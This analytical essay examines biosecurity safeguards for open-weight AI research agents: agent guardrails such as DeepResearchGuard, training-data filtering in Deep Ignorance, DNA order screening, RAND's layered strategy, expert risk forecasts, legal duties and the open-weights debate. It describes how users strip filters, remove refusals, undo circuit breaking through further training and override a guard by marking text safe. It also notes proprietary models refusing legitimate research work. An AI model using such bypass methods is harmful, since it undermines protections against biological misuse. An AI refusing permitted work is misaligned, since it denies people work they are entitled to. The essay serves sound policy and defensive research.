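People can already download open agents and run them privately. These users can delete filters, retrain the model and keep no logs. A protection that works against them has to be built into the model's weights, where it is harder to remove, or applied by an outside organisation whose services, data or materials they still need.

### Filters inside the agent

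DeerFlow and NVIDIA's AI-Q let an operator attach filters but include no rules about biology. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller system called DeepResearchGuard, in which a language model checks the user's request, the research plan, each source and the draft report. The model rates any problem in the request, plan or report from 1 to 3. The run stops if the rating is 3; otherwise the model rewrites the text and the agent continues.

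In a test on 828 research requests, some harmful and some harmless but similarly worded, DeepResearchGuard raised the score for defending against harmful requests by an average of 16.5 percentage points across five models. With GPT-5, for example, the score rose from 47% to 57%. The rate of wrongful refusals with DeepResearchGuard was about 6% for every model, lower than before for all but GPT-4o.

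The check on the draft report missed between 41% and 61% of harmful reports, depending on the model. This check matters most for compilation, because separately harmless pieces come together in the report. The check on sources did worse. The best model detected 35% of cases according to the detailed results, although the paper's text gives 29% as the best figure. When the team added the checks one at a time to an agent running on o4-mini, the check on the user's request, which they added first, produced more than half of the total gain. That check would help less when the request reads like an ordinary literature review. The test requests covered many kinds of harm, so the results don't show how well the system handles biology.

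When DeepResearchGuard is unsure, it asks the user, who can mark the text as safe. This helps a researcher whose harmless question triggered the filter, but it also lets an attacker override the filter.

In most of these experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini checked the text, which requires sending every request and report to a company. An operator who wants to keep them private could use gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text under a policy the operator writes. Their licence lets anyone use and modify them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A university could turn OpenAI's three classes of biological content into a policy and attach one of the models to DeerFlow. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, operators can read the model's full reasoning, so a reviewer could see why it blocked a doctoral student's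 question about a virus.

The university shouldn't expect great accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2% on OpenAI's own test with several policies at once. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks, but few open projects could collect that many examples of dangerous biology.

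### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A user can quickly delete a filter, but teaching a model what was left out of its training takes data and computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by removing text on dual-use biology from the training data and training models from scratch.

Their filter first searched each training document for terms on a blocklist drawn from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier could then read the rest and put back ordinary biology articles. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

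The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They scored at about chance on a version of the WMDP questions that makes guessing harder. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, but the models still resisted this training. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, usually fail within several hundred steps.

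Protections also need to survive harmless further training, because people who build research agents often start from someone else's open model, as the developers of AREX-2 did. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

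It is unclear how much protection 10,000 steps provide. The attack used 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the models' original training text, and took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots or agents. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it retains.

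Filtering also can't help with models that are already public, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### What search puts back

A research agent can read sources as well as draw on what its model learned in training. To test how filtered models perform with relevant text available, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held when the team supplied the abstracts and also trained the models further.

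In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly. But finding the right papers may be much of what a research agent contributes, as Zhang and colleagues' virology exercise suggested.

The test may also overstate how well a filtered model would work as a research agent. The team designed the questions to be easy for anyone with the abstract, and supplied the right abstract each time. An agent has to find and judge the right papers itself, and a model that has read almost nothing about a field may do both badly. Researchers could test this by running filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model in an open scaffold and comparing their reports.

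Making an agent less useful to attackers would also make it less useful to a doctoral student working on a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use literature only for trusted users. This form of trusted access would be useful, but it requires a company to check the users.

### Services and data that the agent needs

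Even a user who runs an open agent at home usually depends on others. The table shows what each of them could do.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | queries, often the pages opened | flag suspicious patterns, close accounts | users can change company or search stored documents |
| Model host | who downloads which model | require registration, remove altered models | copies already downloaded |
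| Data repository | who requests which dataset | limit hazardous data to vetted scientists | data already public |
| DNA supplier | the sequence and the customer | refuse or report an order | suppliers that don't screen, and projects that don't need ordered DNA |

A search company could notice that an account is collecting material on one dangerous pathogen, but a virologist doing ordinary reading can make the same queries as an attacker. Scanning for such queries would also mean examining everyone else's searches, which would intrude on their privacy.

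More simply, model hosts can ask people who they are before letting them download a file. Hugging Face already hosts the WMDP biology documents behind an application form, and it could require the same for models altered to remove their refusals. This would deter casual users, but anyone who got a copy could share it elsewhere, and making another such model takes little effort.

Restricting data could work better, if it happens before publication. Biosecurity researchers proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data by how much they would add to the dangerous abilities of a model trained on them. Higher levels would carry tighter restrictions, while the great majority of biological data would stay open. Steph Guerra of RAND similarly told Axios that governments could fund large new collections of biological data and give legitimate scientists graded access to the parts most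 vulnerable to misuse.

These proposals suit models trained on biological data better than deep research agents, which mostly read articles. A journal can't recall an article that thousands of libraries hold. Restricting new articles would also weaken science, since other laboratories need the methods to check the results. A more modest step would be to publish the findings and keep the few most dangerous details in a repository open only to vetted users. An agent could then report that the details exist but couldn't copy them.

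Biological design tools, which propose sequences or structures rather than text, are a separate weak point. Only 3% had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. A review by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience put 13 of these tools in its highest-risk group, and eight of those are open source. Adding safeguards to the tools may not be enough, because *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that built-in safeguards were ineffective against today's AI agents.

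### Checking DNA orders

Someone who wants to use a report to make a virus may need to order DNA. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that the order shows the supplier what the customer wants and who the customer is. The supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens, check the customer's identity, and stop a dangerous order before it ships. These safeguards don't depend on which agent or model the customer used.

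DNA screening is well suited to the risk from research agents. These agents compile existing literature, so they are most likely to help with threats already described there, and screening works best on sequences already on a list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the US standards agency NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect new sequences designed by AI. That warning is mainly about AI design tools, but it would also apply to a research agent that can operate them.

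Coverage is the bigger weakness, because a determined customer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen. The Belfer Center notes that US screening rules don't bind the whole private market. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) describes global adoption as uneven and proposes that countries and companies adopt the requirements in stages rather than all at once.

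Suppliers are also no longer the only way to turn a design into physical material. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) proposes extending screening to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, and to benchtop machines that make DNA. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends a standard screening system that uses AI, because current lists are applied unevenly. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) proposes checking the records of how a sequence came about before anyone makes it.

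The Institute for Progress counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, a small number for the work required.

### RAND's layers

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (18 August 2026) combines measures of this kind. Its nine measures address an attack at least ten times as deadly as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Guerra, the lead author, groups them under four aims: to manage access to information, keep attackers from getting materials, detect misuse early, and respond to an attack fast enough and trace it well enough to deter others.

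Only the first aim depends much on who controls the AI model. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a state with a weapons programme. The threat of being identified might deter such a state. She would like open models to have safeguards that resist tampering, but told RAND that it is unclear whether anyone will achieve this.

Without refusals, the other layers have to stop more attempts to provide the same protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusals, DNA screening and early detection each stop half of all attempts, independently of one another. One attempt in eight then gets past all three. If attackers use an open agent without refusals, one in four gets through. To bring that back to one in eight, DNA screening would have to stop 75% of attempts instead of 50%. Real layers are unlikely to be independent, because a skilled attacker is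 better at getting past all of them.

### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

The best-known attempt to quantify this is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

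| Scenario | Estimated risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams at virology troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

These figures are judgements, and there is no record of similar epidemics to check them against. The experts also underestimated AI progress. Most people in the survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because part of the increase may reflect what the experts would have inferred from AI passing the test, which is that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought.

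The influenza scenario is also far from anything researchers have observed, including in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. After seeing that trial's results, most participants in a later Forecasting Research Institute exercise slightly lowered their estimates for 2028.

In the survey, safeguards removed almost 90% of the extra risk in the influenza scenario, lowering the total risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. In its key findings, the Institute attributes this to protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In its fuller description, it adds a third condition, that governments require the most advanced models to be proprietary. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies to a world without the strongest open agents. The published summary doesn't give the risk that would remain with open weights and mandatory DNA screening, which is the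 more relevant figure here.

### Who has legal duties?

The EU AI Act (2024) places its main safety duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Providers that release a model's weights openly are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

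Many of the models that a private user can run fall below that line. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. A 27-billion-parameter model, the size of the one behind AREX-2, would reach the threshold only after

10²⁵ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹³

tokens, or about 62 trillion. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, but it has to decide to do so.

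Under the EU AI Act, someone who publishes only a scaffold isn't providing a general-purpose model. The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules, such as having to tell people they are talking to a machine. Retraining a model can make someone its new provider, but the Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original, far more than it takes to remove refusals.

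The US state laws also focus on large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large developers of frontier models. Neither law requires volunteer developers to test a scaffold for biological risk.

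California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. If an agent combines 30 public papers into one procedure, every fact in it may be public even though nothing similar in form exists elsewhere. A court could rule either way on whether the exclusion covers such a compilation. The ruling would matter little for open scaffolds, whose publishers have no duty anyway, but it could affect what OpenAI has to report about its own research agent.

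### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, US officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, about two dozen companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face, published a letter asking policymakers to protect open weights, according to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reports 77 signatories.

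The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which let people learn from existing technology and improve it. Microsoft adds that a company with its own copy of a model can keep control of its data and doesn't depend on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

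Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that he called a ban protectionist and ineffective. He asked instead for limits on chip exports to China, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and stronger safety tests of all models, open and closed. He also worries about models being "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

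Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models that only it can run, while Nvidia gains from any model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. These financial interests are a reason to check both sides' claims but don't make either argument wrong.

Hugging Face's own experience supports the letter, since the company needed open models to investigate the July break-in after closed ones refused some of the work. Biologists can face the same problem when a proprietary agent refuses a legitimate request. A laboratory can also run an open agent on unpublished results that it doesn't want to send to a company.

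Safety research has gained at least as much from open weights. Yu and colleagues could measure the effect of removing refusals only because they had the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could attack them. Open weights also stay the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later. SecureBio couldn't rely on that with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusals changed within three months.

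Some of these benefits don't require the most capable model. O'Brien and colleagues got their results with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Scientists who want the best research agent have a stronger case for access to frontier weights, but an attacker would want those weights too.

Since Amodei and Microsoft both reject a ban, much of the practical disagreement is about what developers should have to show before releasing weights. For research agents, a useful test would evaluate the model with its refusals removed and a search tool available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model trained on filtered data could pass a test of memory alone but become dangerous once it can search for the missing information.
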